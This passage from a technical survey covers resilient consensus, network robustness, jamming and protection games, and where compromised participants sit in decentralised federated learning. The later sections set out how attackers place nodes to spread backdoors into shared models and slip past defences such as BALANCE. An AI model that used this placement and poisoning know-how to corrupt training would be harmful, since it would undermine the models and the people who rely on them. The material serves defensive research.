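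Trimming also doesn't stop the drift caused by noise. An agent compares reports only with one another and with its own value, so it can't detect when all of them have shifted together. LeBlanc and colleagues also distinguish their filter from methods that make averaging less sensitive to bad measurements. Those methods assume that an agent with a bad measurement still cooperates, and they aren't designed for one that deliberately keeps sending false values.

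Choosing F also involves a tradeoff. If F is too low, attackers can get values through the filter. If it is too high, the network may not be robust enough for the agents to agree, as with F = 1 in the two cliques. A complete network allows a higher F. With ten agents, the conditions allow up to four malicious ones if each must send every neighbour the same value, and up to three if they can send different values to different neighbours, which matches the classical limit. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapt the filter to language models, which score their neighbours' answers and discard the F lowest-scoring ones.

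The network needs to be robust only in some rounds. In another simulation, LeBlanc and colleagues removed about half of the links at random in nine of every ten rounds, and the normal agents still agreed, but more slowly. The proof requires robust rounds to recur at bounded intervals, which random link failures usually allow but a deliberate jammer might not.

*Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) notes that practical networks may not meet such strict conditions, and instead has agents detect errors and compensate for them. In *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022), agents relay messages across several links, so each can compare reports from beyond its immediate neighbours. *Resilient Randomized Quantized Consensus* (2017) has normal agents update at random times that malicious agents can't predict. This makes an attack harder to coordinate, but the network still has to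 be (F + 1, F + 1)-robust.

### Checking and building robust networks

It is hard to tell whether a given network is robust. The definition covers every pair of separate groups of agents, and the number of pairs roughly triples with each extra agent. The 14-agent network has 2,375,101 pairs, and a network of 50 agents has about 4 × 10²³. The problem is coNP-complete, so there is almost certainly no efficient method that works for all networks.

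Simple tests can identify some robust networks. According to *Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents* (2020), a network of n agents is (r, s)-robust for every s if each agent has at least r + n/2 neighbours. To withstand two malicious agents in a team of 100, this test would require 53 neighbours per agent, or at least 2,650 links. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) also uses a condition on the number of neighbours, so that robots can maintain it as they move.

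It is much easier to build a robust network from the start. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that an (r, s)-robust network stays (r, s)-robust if each new agent links to at least r + s − 1 existing agents, no matter which. For example, five fully linked agents form a (3, 3)-robust network. If each new agent then links to any five existing agents, the network can grow to 100 agents with only 485 links and still withstand any two malicious ones. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) looks for the fewest links that give a network the highest possible robustness.

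New agents can choose their links at random, so networks that grow by chance can also be robust. In preferential attachment, a common model of such growth, new agents tend to link to agents that already have many links. Zhang and Sundaram show that this produces r-robust networks if the original network is r-robust and each new agent forms at least r links. In large networks where every pair of agents is equally likely to be linked, r-robustness appears at essentially the same density of links as a connectivity of r. Random networks therefore typically lack the wide gap between connectivity and robustness seen in the two cliques, which arises when tightly knit groups have few links between them.

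### Malicious agents placed by lot

The worst-case conditions may be stricter than necessary if faults strike agents at random. Pirani and colleagues give the example of a network of n agents that would split in two if it lost one particular agent. A random fault hits that agent with probability 1/n, while an attacker would target it deliberately.

The filter allows an exact comparison on a ring of 100 agents, each linked to its three nearest neighbours on each side, with F = 1. This ring belongs to the family of networks in *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017). It is 3-robust, so malicious agents can't prevent agreement or push it outside the normal range as long as no normal agent has more than one malicious neighbour.

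Two malicious agents share a normal neighbour if they are at most six places apart. They can then pull the whole team to any value. Their shared neighbours can discard only one of the two false reports, so they move towards the other. Agents further along then have at least two neighbours with shifted values, and they follow in turn. An attacker that chooses its targets needs only two agents side by side. If chance places the malicious agents once and for all, the probability that some pair is close enough is:

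| Malicious agents out of 100 | Placed by lot | Placed by an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 12% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 100% |
| 4 | 57% | 100% |
| 5 | 77% | 100% |

The malicious agents behave the same in both columns and never move, so the comparison isolates the effect of choosing which agents to attack. The choice matters a great deal for two agents and much less for five. To rule out harm from any two neighbours, the designer could set F = 2 and link each agent to five others on each side, which takes 500 links instead of 300.

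Nobody seems to have directly measured how often randomly placed malicious agents do harm in networks known to fail the worst-case condition. One obstacle is that the condition can't be checked on a large network. The closest evidence comes from simulations in *Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents*, which used ten random layouts of 100 agents in a square field 100 metres wide. Each agent could communicate with all others within a certain radius. The filter had F = 5, and the malicious agents were placed at random and always reported negative values.

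With up to five stationary malicious agents, the normal agents rarely agreed when the radius was 30 metres or less, but agreed in most layouts when it was larger. Many of the networks that reached agreement probably did not meet the worst-case condition. For F = 5, that condition requires every agent to have at least ten neighbours, but at a radius of 30 metres an agent in a corner of the field would have only about seven.

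With more than five malicious agents, success was still common at radii between 30 and 40 metres. Having fewer links helped, because many agents had at most five malicious neighbours even though the network contained more. These results are encouraging for random failures, but the attack was simple. The malicious agents' values were always far below everyone else's, so a filter that discards extremes easily removes them.

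### Malicious agents that move

All the conditions in the table of threats assume that the same agents stay malicious. *Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents* also considers attackers that move from one agent to another. These are harder to defend against because an agent the attacker has just left still holds a corrupted value. In one version, recovered agents know they were under attack and stay silent for two rounds while they repair their values. The network then has to be (4F + 1, 2F + 1)-robust, compared with (F + 1, F + 1)-robust when attackers do not move. With ten agents and F = 1, another version requires a complete network.

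In the simulations, the moving attackers picked new targets at random in every round. Once there were more than F of them, success fell to zero almost immediately, even at radii where extra stationary attackers often did no harm. Both kinds of attacker had random targets, so choice of target can't explain the difference. The main reason is movement, although the agents also used a different version of the filter against moving attackers.

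In the 100-agent ring, two malicious agents placed at random once have a 12% chance of being close enough to beat the filter. If they move to new random positions every round, they have a 99% chance of being close enough at least once within 36 rounds. Like the randomly redrawn impostors in the coordination game, a weak attacker that keeps moving can succeed by waiting until it is in a favourable position.

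## Games between attackers and defenders over links and protection

An attacker can disrupt a team by knocking out agents or jamming the links between them, without sending false values. Much of the interest in how such attacks differ from accidents goes back to *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000), which compared removing nodes at random with removing the best-connected ones first.

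### Losing the hubs

They simulated two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the even kind, nodes are linked at random, so most have about four links. The other kind grows by preferential attachment, which produces a few hubs and many nodes with very few links.

In the hub network, the average shortest path between the remaining nodes stayed the same when 5% of nodes failed at random, but doubled when the 5% with the most links were removed. Random failures rarely hit hubs because there are so few of them. In the even network, path lengths depended little on which nodes were lost. Both cases permanently remove the same number of nodes, so the comparison isolates the effect of choosing which ones to remove.

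The hub network broke into small fragments once an attack had removed about 18% of its nodes. Random failure shrank it slowly, with no sharp break until losses became extreme. Albert and colleagues report that the even network broke apart after losing about 28% of its nodes, whether to failure or attack.

The figure for random failure in the even network is too low. Removing a fraction f of the nodes at random leaves the others with an average of 4(1 − f) links, and a large connected cluster remains as long as that average is above 1. The even network should therefore keep such a cluster until 75% of its nodes have failed. Choosing the targets matters in both networks, but more in the one with hubs.

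The same test showed a larger difference on a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes. Randomly removing 2.5% of the nodes had no effect on path lengths, while removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled them. The network broke apart when about 3% of the nodes were removed, starting with the most linked. But each node on this map is a whole domain, such as a provider's network, so to break the network apart an attacker would have to completely disable nearly 200 of the largest domains. The paper compares the 2.5% with a failure rate of 0.33% for routers, which are much smaller than domains.

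### Buying protection against random attacks

Unlike the nodes in these simulations, the agents in *Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013) can protect themselves. Each agent buys a level of protection q, which is its probability of being immune. An attacker then infects one agent, and the infection spreads along the links to every non-immune agent it can reach. Each agent tries to minimise its probability of infection plus the cost of its protection.

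A random attack hits each agent with the same probability, however much protection it has bought. An agent therefore buys protection until the marginal cost equals the probability that the infection reaches it. It ignores the infections it would pass on, so it always buys less than would be best for the group, given what the others have bought. If all agents are in the same position and buy the same amount, the group is underprotected.

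In other networks, some agents may buy too much, because one agent's protection is a substitute for another's. When one agent buys less, its neighbours are in more danger and buy more. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with a central agent linked to four others:

| | Central agent | Each outer agent | Expected infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents choose | 0.2 | 1 | 0.16 |
| What is best for the group | 1 | 0.2 | 0.64 |

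The outer agents protect themselves fully because the central agent doesn't. Protecting only the central agent would be much cheaper, even though infections would be four times as common.

The cost function printed in the working paper doesn't support the first row, because an outer agent would do better with protection of about 0.45. Both rows are correct under some other cost functions, such as one where the marginal cost of protection rises to 0.2 over the first fifth of the scale and then more slowly to 0.36 at full protection. With that function, the group's total cost from infections and protection is 1.16 in the first row and 0.96 in the second.

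Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the network has no loops and the cost of protection rises steeply enough, random attacks cause at least as many infections as would be best for the group. An agent in greater danger then buys more protection, but never enough to end up safer than before. The cost function in the example does not rise steeply enough.

### Two agents with no link between them

A strategic attacker sees how much protection each agent has bought before choosing a target. This gives agents another reason to buy protection, because it can divert the attack to another agent.

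Even two agents with no link, who cannot infect each other, may never settle on how much protection to buy. An attacker that can aim perfectly at no cost always hits the agent with less protection. When both have the same amount, each gains by buying slightly more than the other. When one has more, it can save money by cutting back until it is only just ahead. These adjustments never end if full protection is prohibitively expensive.

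They do settle if precise aiming is costly. Suppose the attacker hits agent 1 with probability a₁ and agent 2 with probability a₂ = 1 − a₁, and pays ω(a₁² + a₂²)/2, which is lowest when it treats both alike. An attack on an agent with protection q succeeds with probability 1 − q. The attacker does best by choosing

a₁ = 1/2 + (q₂ − q₁)/(2ω).

Let protection cost q²/2. Agent 1 then loses a₁(1 − q₁) + q₁²/2 on average. A little more protection helps it in two ways. It makes an attack on agent 1 less likely to succeed, which is worth a₁, and it makes such an attack less likely to happen, which is worth (1 − q₁)/(2ω). Agent 1 buys protection until these two benefits together equal the marginal cost, q₁. Since the agents are alike, both end up with

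q = 1/2 + (1 − q)/(2ω), or q = (ω + 1)/(2ω + 1).

For ω = 1, each agent buys a protection level of 2/3. The best level for the pair is 1/2, which they would also buy against a random attack. The second benefit helps each agent individually but not the pair, because every attack that agent 1 avoids falls on agent 2. Each agent loses 0.389 on average, compared with 0.375 if both bought 1/2.

When the two agents are equally protected, the strategic attacker hits each one half the time, as a random attacker would. The agents spend more on protection against the strategic attacker only because it would target whichever agent was less protected.

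For larger groups in which all positions are alike, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that agents buy too much protection when aiming is easy enough for the attacker, and too little when it is so hard that the attack is almost random. They also note that an attacker who chooses targets by their position in the network, but ignores their protection, has much the same effect on spending as a random one, because agents can't divert such an attacker by buying more protection.

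### One model under both kinds of attack

De Witte, Frasca and colleagues (2019) solve the same model for deliberate and random attackers in *Protecting shared information in networks*. Each of n agents owns one confidential document, and copies pass along each link with some probability. The attacker targets one agent and, if the attack succeeds, steals every document that agent holds. Each agent cares only about its own document.

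The results depend on D, the average number of documents an agent holds, including its own. D is 1 if nobody shares anything and n if everyone has everything. In networks where all positions are alike, and with the same costs as for the pair above and ω = 1, the levels of protection are:

- 1/n for agents that expect a random attack
- [(n − D)D + 1]/[(n − D)D + n] for agents that expect a strategic one
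- D/n for the group's benefit, whichever attack it faces.

For ten agents this gives:

| Documents held per agent | Best for the group | Agents expect a random attack | Agents expect a strategic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Under random attack, no agent in this model buys too much protection. An agent's protection affects only raids on that agent, so the others' choices don't change how much it wants to buy. Under strategic attack, agents with few shared documents buy far too much, as the unlinked pair does. When everyone holds every document, an agent gains nothing by diverting the raid to another agent, because the attacker steals the same documents there. The agents then buy as little as they would against a random attack, even though protection is most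 valuable to the group in this case.

De Witte and colleagues also find that, in a large star-shaped network, leaving a few agents unprotected to draw the attack is worse than protecting agents so that all are equally attractive targets. If each link passes on a document half the time, using an outer agent as a decoy leaves the group about 4% worse off, because the decoy holds copies of a quarter of the other agents' documents. Some earlier studies recommended decoys, and De Witte and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the cost of protection, which rises faster in their model than in the earlier ones.

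### Jamming links and restoring them

In these models, all the protection is in place before the attack. A defender may also be able to repair damage during an attack, especially if the attacker jams links and leaves the agents intact. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* notes that removing a node does more damage than removing a link because it also removes all the node's links, so a jammer has to choose carefully which links to jam.

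Nugraha, Cetinkaya and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Resilient Network Games with Applications to Multi-Agent Consensus*, study a team that is trying to reach consensus by averaging while an attacker jams its links. A central defender can restore a jammed link by having the agents transmit more strongly. The two play round after round:

1. All links work for a fixed waiting time.
2. The attacker chooses which links to jam and for how long.
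3. After a fixed delay, the defender chooses which of these links to restore and for how long.
4. When the attacker stops, all links work again and the next round begins.

Both players start with a stock of energy that recharges at a constant rate. Each link they jam or restore uses energy in proportion to how long they jam or restore it.

The attacker's and defender's payoffs depend on a connectivity score. If the network is connected, its score is the number of links an attacker would have to cut to split it. If it is split, its score is minus the number of links needed to rejoin it. A ring scores 2, and a network in three pieces scores −2. The defender's payoff is the score summed over the time of the attack, minus its energy costs. The attacker's payoff is the negative of that summed score, minus its own costs.

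Nugraha and colleagues solve each round backwards. They find the defender's best reply to every possible attack, and then the attack that does best against those replies. There are four possible outcomes:

- The attacker does nothing.
- The attacker jams until it runs out of energy, and the defender doesn't respond.
- The attacker jams only until the defender is ready to respond, and then stops.
- The attacker jams until it runs out of energy, and the defender restores links for as long as it can.

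In a network of two agents, the single link scores 1 when it works and −1 when it is jammed. Jamming therefore earns the attacker 1 per unit of time, minus the cost of jamming, so the attacker never attacks if that cost is above 1. Restoring the link raises the score by 2, so the defender doesn't respond if the cost of restoring it is above 2. Above these costs, the players also stay inactive on every larger network.

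If jamming reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.4 per unit of time, the attacker gains 0.6 per unit of time while the link is down and loses 1.4 while the defender keeps it working. The attacker keeps jamming after the defender responds only if the defender has enough energy to restore the link for at most 30% of the remaining time. Otherwise, it stops early and waits for the next round. A defender with a large energy reserve can therefore shorten an attack without using any of that energy.

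Jamming can only delay consensus in this game, because all the links work during every waiting time and the attacker's energy is limited. In a simulation with four agents and five links, the agents came within 0.5 of one another after 1.04 units of time with no attack, 1.54 with a weak attacker and about 4 with a stronger one. Jamming two links would have split the network, but the attacker jammed all five so that the defender had to restore more of them. When all four agents were linked to one another, the attacker stopped early in each round, and the agents agreed sooner than when they were linked in a line.

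### When jamming can prevent consensus

In a later game, from *A Rolling Horizon Game Considering Network Effect in Cluster Forming* (Nugraha, Cetinkaya and colleagues, 2023), the attacker can act at every step and can also use strong jamming, which takes more energy and which the defender can't undo. Both players plan several steps ahead, carry out the first part of their plans, and then plan again. The attacker moves first at each step. Its payoff rises with the differences between the agents' values and with how finely it has split the team into groups. The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's.

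Whether the team agrees depends largely on the attacker's income, meaning the energy it gains per step. Let λ be the smallest number of links whose loss would split the network. Nugraha and colleagues prove that:

- The team always reaches consensus if the attacker's income can't pay for normal jamming of λ links at every step.
- If the players care only about the agents' values, the team always reaches consensus unless that income can pay for strong jamming of λ links at every step.
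- The attacker can prevent consensus if its income pays for strong jamming of every link.

None of these conditions for agreement depends on how quickly the defender gains energy. Even a defender that recharges slowly will eventually have enough energy to undo normal jamming, and the agents need only occasional contact. Faster recharging only makes them agree sooner.

The second result fails if the players also care about group size. The defender may then keep reconnecting agents that already agree, to make the groups larger, while agents with different values stay apart.

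The second and third conditions can be far apart. For ten agents in a ring, an income that supports fewer than two strongly jammed links per step is too little, and one that supports ten is certainly enough. If all ten agents are linked to one another, the corresponding figures are nine and 45. For that network, Nugraha and colleagues prove that nine is enough if the players plan only one step ahead and care only about the agents' values.

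They also tested a network of four agents in which three are all linked to one another and the fourth is connected by a single link. An attacker that could strongly jam one link per step failed to prevent consensus, although it could have cut off the fourth agent forever by jamming that single link at every step. It planned only two steps ahead and probably used its energy on links between agents whose values differed more.

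The attacker clearly succeeded with an income of 1.4 links per step. The sum of the squared differences between agents started at 1,875 and was still 235 after 20 steps. Nugraha and colleagues also count an income of 1.2 as a success, but in that case the sum had fallen to 1.3 after 20 steps, so the agents may just have needed more time to agree.

### Jamming at random

Suppose a jammer blocks two links at every step on a ring of ten agents, with no defender. Removing any two links splits the ring, so the jammer gains nothing from knowing the network's layout. If it picks two new links at random at each step, every pair of neighbours can still communicate most of the time, and the team reaches consensus. If it picks two links at random once and keeps them jammed, the two parts of the ring never agree. The jammer therefore does better by staying in place, whereas a weak attacker in the coordination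 game does better by moving.

If all ten agents are linked to one another, the jammer must also choose its links well. Jamming nine links can isolate an agent, but only if they are all of that agent's links. A jammer with a map of the network can easily choose them. One that jams a fixed set of nine links, drawn at random from the 45, has about one chance in 89 million of splitting the team.

### An attacker that aims for breakdown

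In a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game, one player commits to a plan and the other sees it before responding. The agents that buy protection are leaders. *Adversary-as-Agents* (Dey, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to wireless networks that reach consensus by trimmed averaging, giving less weight to neighbours that have often been inconsistent. The operator first chooses the network and the filter's settings. The attacker then divides a budget among several kinds of attack, such as jamming, compromising nodes and eavesdropping.

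The model converts spending on each kind of attack into an equivalent fraction of corrupted agents. Dividing this by the fraction at which consensus breaks down gives u, and the attacker's payoff is proportional to u/(1 − u), which rises from 1 at u = 0.5 to 9 at u = 0.9 and 99 at u = 0.99.

With such a payoff, the attacker does better by concentrating its spending. If corruption grew in proportion to spending, bringing two kinds of attack halfway to breakdown would yield a payoff of 2, while bringing one to 90% and the other to 10% would yield about 9.1. In the model, each further unit of spending corrupts less than the one before, but Dey and colleagues prove that the attacker still brings some kinds of attack as close to breakdown as allowed and spends only leftover money on the rest. The attacker favours attacks on functions that the network can't easily replace. The operator can respond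 by adding links or making more functions interchangeable.

The proof assumes that enough spending on any one kind of attack could cause breakdown. If the network can keep corruption below that level, the attacker may do better by spreading the budget across several kinds. The steep rise in the payoff near breakdown is also an assumption about how service deteriorates. Dey and colleagues prove that agreement slows as corruption approaches the limit, but that doesn't determine the exact shape of the payoff.

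In simulations, the model predicted the point of breakdown with a typical error of 0.014. Its ranking of threats had a Kendall correlation of 0.34 with the measured damage to consensus. If there were no ties, it ordered about two thirds of pairs of threats correctly, compared with about half for the standard threat catalogues tested. An operator could use such a ranking to decide what to inspect first, but it is too rough to justify leaving the lower-ranked threats undefended.

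### Preparing for the wrong attack

A designer who expects only random failures has good reason to choose a network with hubs, since it has shorter paths and survives almost any number of random losses. But if an attacker removes the hubs, that network breaks apart after losing 18% of its nodes, compared with 28% for the even network. A designer who chooses the even network loses little if all failures are random, because that network still holds together until three quarters of its nodes are gone.

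A defender that expects only random interference may see no need to restore links, since the agents will reach consensus anyway. But a persistent attacker can then keep the team split with normal jamming. A defender that is ready to restore links forces the attacker to use strong jamming, at least when the players care only about the agents' values. If strong jamming takes three times as much energy, splitting a ring takes six units of energy per step instead of two. Extra links increase the energy needed further, because they raise λ, the minimum number of links the attacker must jam to split the team.

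With protection, a wrong guess can be expensive in either direction. In the model of de Witte and colleagues, agents in identical positions buy equal amounts, so even a strategic attacker hits them all with equal probability. The group's total loss therefore depends on which attack the agents expect, and the attack they actually face makes no difference. For the team of ten, stolen documents and protection together cost:

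| Documents held per agent | Best possible | Agents expect a random attack | Agents expect a strategic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.86 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.85 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 4.55 | 4.04 |
| 8 | 4.80 | 7.25 | 4.91 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.05 | 9.05 |

Expecting a strategic attacker nearly doubles the agents' losses when they share nothing. But when each holds eight documents, agents that expect a strategic attacker come close to the best result, and those that expect a random attack lose about 50% more.

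A central planner who sets everyone's protection doesn't need to know whether an attack will be random or strategic, because the best level is the same for both. If the planner can only influence the agents' own choices, the right policy depends on which attack they expect. If they expect a random attack, the planner should subsidise protection whenever they share documents. If they expect a strategic attack, the planner should tax protection when each agent holds fewer than about seven documents and subsidise it when each holds more.

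## Where compromised participants sit in decentralised training

In federated learning, participants train a shared machine-learning model without pooling their data. Hospitals, for example, can keep their patient records and exchange only the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Usually a central server averages everyone's models and sends back the result. Decentralised federated learning has no server. In each round, every participant trains its model on its own data, sends the model to its neighbours in a network, and takes a weighted average of its own model and theirs. This is consensus by averaging, except that participants average a long list of numbers instead of a single height, and train before every average.

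A compromised participant can send its neighbours a harmful model. If all participants exchange models directly with each other, or a server averages all the models, the harm reaches the whole team in one round, whichever participant sent it. In any other network, the harm has to spread from neighbour to neighbour, so an attacker may benefit from choosing its position.

Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, measure how much an attacker gains by choosing which nodes to compromise. The attacker chooses these nodes before training and does not change them. The budget and the harmful behaviour are the same for every placement, so the comparisons isolate the effect of placement.

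### Scoring a placement

There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five participants out of 50, too many to test each by training. Gabrielli and Tolomei instead calculate a score, Byzantine Placement Influence, from the communication network alone. They assume that a compromised participant trains normally but adds the same perturbation to the model it sends in every round.

Two linked nodes give each other's models a weight of 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of links of whichever node has more. Each node gives its own model the remaining weight. If W is the table of these weights, the entry (Wᵗ)ᵢⱼ is the weight that reaches node i from node j after t rounds of averaging. With H as the set of honest nodes and B as the set of compromised ones, the score over T rounds is

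Φ_T = (1/|H|) Σ (Wᵗ)ᵢⱼ, summed over all i in H, all j in B and t = 1, …, T.

This is the total weight that reaches an average honest node from the compromised ones.

In a star of five nodes, a hub is linked to four leaves. Every link has a weight of 1/5, so the hub keeps 1/5 for its own model and each leaf keeps 4/5. If the attacker holds the hub, each leaf receives a weight of 0.2 in the first round, and the score is 0.20. If the attacker holds a leaf, the hub receives 0.2 and the other three leaves receive nothing, so the score is 0.05. In the second round, the hub passes on some of the compromised leaf's push, and each honest leaf receives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. This round adds (0.2 + 3 × 0.04)/4 = 0.08 to the compromised leaf's score.

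In general, the hub scores 0.2T and a leaf scores 0.2T − 0.75(1 − 0.8ᵀ):

| Rounds | Hub compromised | One leaf compromised | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 6.00 | 5.25 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 20.00 | 19.25 | 1.04 |

The gap never exceeds 0.75, which the leaf makes up in fewer than four more rounds. The same is true of any connected network with these weights, because repeated averaging spreads each push evenly. Wherever they are, k compromised nodes among n eventually add k/n to the score in every round. In this model, a good position mainly speeds up the effect, as it did with the stuck altimeter.

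### When a head start lasts

The ratio tends to 1 only because the weights are the same in both directions along each link. If every node instead took the plain average of its own model and its neighbours', as the drones did, a push from the hub would in the long run reach the others with a weight of 5/13 and a push from a leaf with a weight of 2/13, so the ratio would settle at 2.5.

Honest training can also make a compromised hub's advantage over a compromised leaf permanent. The score does not account for honest nodes continuing to learn from good data, which can undo some of the damage. If training removed half of the accumulated push in every round, the average push in the honest nodes would level off at 0.2 with a compromised hub and 0.075 with a compromised leaf. The leaf would never catch up, because much of its push would fade as it spread.

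Backdoors are likely to fade in this way. A model with a backdoor works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an image, and then gives the attacker's chosen answer. Gabrielli and Tolomei note that a backdoor's effect extends only a limited number of steps from its source.

Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, found that a compromised node's position in the network mattered mainly early in training. They compromised three of 60 nodes and had them send exaggerated updates. When the models had reached about 90% accuracy on normal images, backdoors from well-connected nodes were generally twice as successful as those from randomly chosen nodes. Once accuracy reached 97%, the attack was highly successful from any position. Designers may stop training before then, in which case the early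 advantage would be enough for the attacker. Random link failures, which made honest nodes miss some of their neighbours' updates, also helped the attacker early on.

### Six kinds of network

Gabrielli and Tolomei tested their score on 50-node networks, each with five compromised nodes, trained for 30 rounds to recognise handwritten digits. To find a high-scoring set of nodes, they repeatedly added the node that raised the score most, then swapped single nodes until no swap raised the score further.

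In one attack, every compromised node pushed its model in the same arbitrary direction. Averaged over six kinds of network, accuracy fell by 16.1 percentage points with random placement and 20.9 with high-scoring placement. The other attack was a backdoor, and there placement made a larger difference. This table gives the share of triggered images on which the backdoor worked:

| Network | Random | Most links | Spread apart | High score |
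|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of tight groups | 39% | 37% | 43% | 44% |
| Tight groups with more links between them | 41% | 39% | 46% | 45% |
| Hubs from preferential attachment | 20% | 50% | 34% | 60% |
| Communities with some popular members | 27% | 56% | 30% | 65% |
| Dense core and sparse periphery | 17% | 50% | 32% | 61% |
| Nodes linked to others close by | 32% | 29% | 36% | 49% |

Choosing the nodes with the most links works well in networks with hubs or a core, but slightly worse than a random draw in the other three networks. Spreading the nodes apart shows roughly the opposite pattern. The high-scoring sets do best, or come within a percentage point of the best, on every network.

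These are averages of five runs, with only one random draw per run, so the small differences in the top two rows could be due to chance. Most positions in those networks are much alike, and an attacker gains little from a map of the network. But in the network with a core, a map more than triples the backdoor's success.

An attacker who uses knowledge of the network's structure poorly can do worse than one who chooses nodes at random. In the last network, choosing nodes by eigenvector centrality, which rates nodes highly if their neighbours also rate highly, gave a backdoor success rate of only 15%, less than half the rate for random placement.

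Each push has a total weight of 1, shared among all the nodes, including the compromised ones. Any weight that stays with a compromised node or passes to another is wasted, so the highest-scoring set is the one that sends the least weight back to its own members. This favours central nodes, because a hub sends most of its push away, but it also favours spreading the compromised nodes out, because neighbouring hubs send much of their push to each other. In the star, an attacker that already holds the hub gains nothing in the first round by adding a leaf, because the leaf's only neighbour is the hub.

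### Central nodes or distant ones

An earlier method relied on spreading out alone. Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning Networks*, proposed MaxSpAN-FL, short for "Maximally Spread-out Adversaries in a Network". This is the "spread apart" method in the table. It works as follows:

1. Divide the number of nodes by the number of attackers. With 25 nodes and five attackers, the answer is 5.
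2. Around every node, mark out a region of about that many nearby nodes.
3. Pick the first compromised node at random.
4. Keep adding the node whose region overlaps least with the regions already taken.

In an extended version, *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025), Piaseczny and colleagues let each chosen position then move, with some probability, to its most central neighbour. These moves, which they call hops, all happen before training, so this attacker still keeps the same targets throughout training.

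The tests on clothing images used 25 nodes, five of them compromised. In sparse networks that link nearby nodes, final accuracy was 20.6% with spreading, 19.9% with spreading and hops, 21.4% with random placement and 34.3% with the most central nodes. Again, the main advantage of spreading over random placement was speed. It lowered final accuracy only slightly more, but accuracy reached its lowest point around round 60, a level that random placement had not reached by round 100. Compromising the most central nodes did far less damage, probably because they were bunched together.

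To take speed into account, Piaseczny and colleagues add up the accuracy lost in every round. By that measure, which placement is best depends on the network:

- In networks with links between nearby nodes, spreading beat random placement by 17% when links were sparse and 22% when they were dense, but lost by 2% in between.
- In sparse networks grown by preferential attachment, central nodes did about 4% more damage than spread-out ones. With slightly more links random placement was best, and with many more links spreading was.
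- In networks with links placed at random, all the methods did about equally well, especially when there were many links.

MaxSpAN-FL spreads compromised nodes across the network, so when an attacker has only one node, it picks the location at random. In a ten-node network, compromising the most central node did about 20% more damage than compromising a random one. Choosing locations well also gave less of an advantage when the participants had very different data.

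The paper includes a theoretical argument that the most central nodes are not the best targets, but it doesn't support the experiments. The proof assumes that all nodes have the same number of links. In a connected network of that kind, every node has the same eigenvector centrality, so the method the proof is meant to criticise can't distinguish between nodes.

Random failures can weaken an attack launched from carefully chosen positions. Piaseczny and colleagues also removed nodes and links at random after the attacker had chosen its positions. In the networks of nearby nodes, final accuracy under the hopping attack rose from 21.9% with few failures to 27.6% with many. In sparse networks grown by preferential attachment, placing the attacker's nodes at random led to the lowest final accuracy at all but the mildest level of failure. Such networks easily split into pieces, which may cut off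 carefully chosen attacker nodes from most of the others.

### Filters against chosen placements

All these networks averaged models without any defence. Many systems instead use robust aggregation rules, such as trimming filters, to limit the influence of suspicious models. Placement would not matter if such a rule removed every harmful model, but most rules depend on how many of a node's neighbours are honest.

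In *Impact of Network Topology on Byzantine Resilience in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Bhattacharya, Helo and Siegel (2024) tested two aggregation rules on a 128-node network with hubs. Krum keeps the one model closest to a group of the others, and the geometric median takes a central point among all the models. The researchers chose the positions of the compromised nodes but had those nodes send random numbers in place of their parameters.

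With 30% of the nodes compromised at random, accuracy was still about 87%. Compromising the 15% of nodes with the most links reduced accuracy only to 89%, but compromising the top 25% reduced it to 5% with Krum and 15% with the geometric median, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

The sudden fall makes sense if one counts compromised neighbours instead of compromised nodes. In a large network of this kind, the best-connected fraction f of the nodes has about √f of all the link ends, so the top 15% make up about 39% of a typical node's neighbours and the top 25% make up half. Both rules work only if most of the models a node receives come from honest nodes. If compromised nodes were placed at random, half of all nodes would have to be compromised to have the same effect. In the experiments, accuracy did collapse to 12% when 60% were compromised at random.

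Syros and colleagues tested defences against backdoors from well-connected nodes, with 10% of the nodes compromised. With a trimming filter, the backdoor still worked every time. Their own defence limits the size of every update, but the limit is ten times as high for a node's own updates as for its neighbours'. After 200 rounds with this defence, the backdoor never worked, and accuracy on normal images was 96%. This is stronger evidence than a test with randomly placed compromised nodes would be, although the selection method may not find the most damaging set of nodes.

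### A defence that looked stronger than it was

Researchers who test defences often pay little attention to where the attackers are. According to Gabrielli and Tolomei, some choose the positions at random and others by hand, and one evaluation used the last participants in the numbering. The two warn that a defence can appear to work only because the attackers were badly placed.

To demonstrate this they retested BALANCE, a defence from Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*. With BALANCE, each node compares every model it receives with its own, and accepts only those within a certain distance. The limit tightens as training goes on. The retest used two of the original networks, each with 20 nodes, four of them compromised, and changed only which four. The backdoor's average success was:

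| Network | Original positions | High-scoring positions |
|---|---|---|
| Links placed at random | 39.2% | 99.8% |
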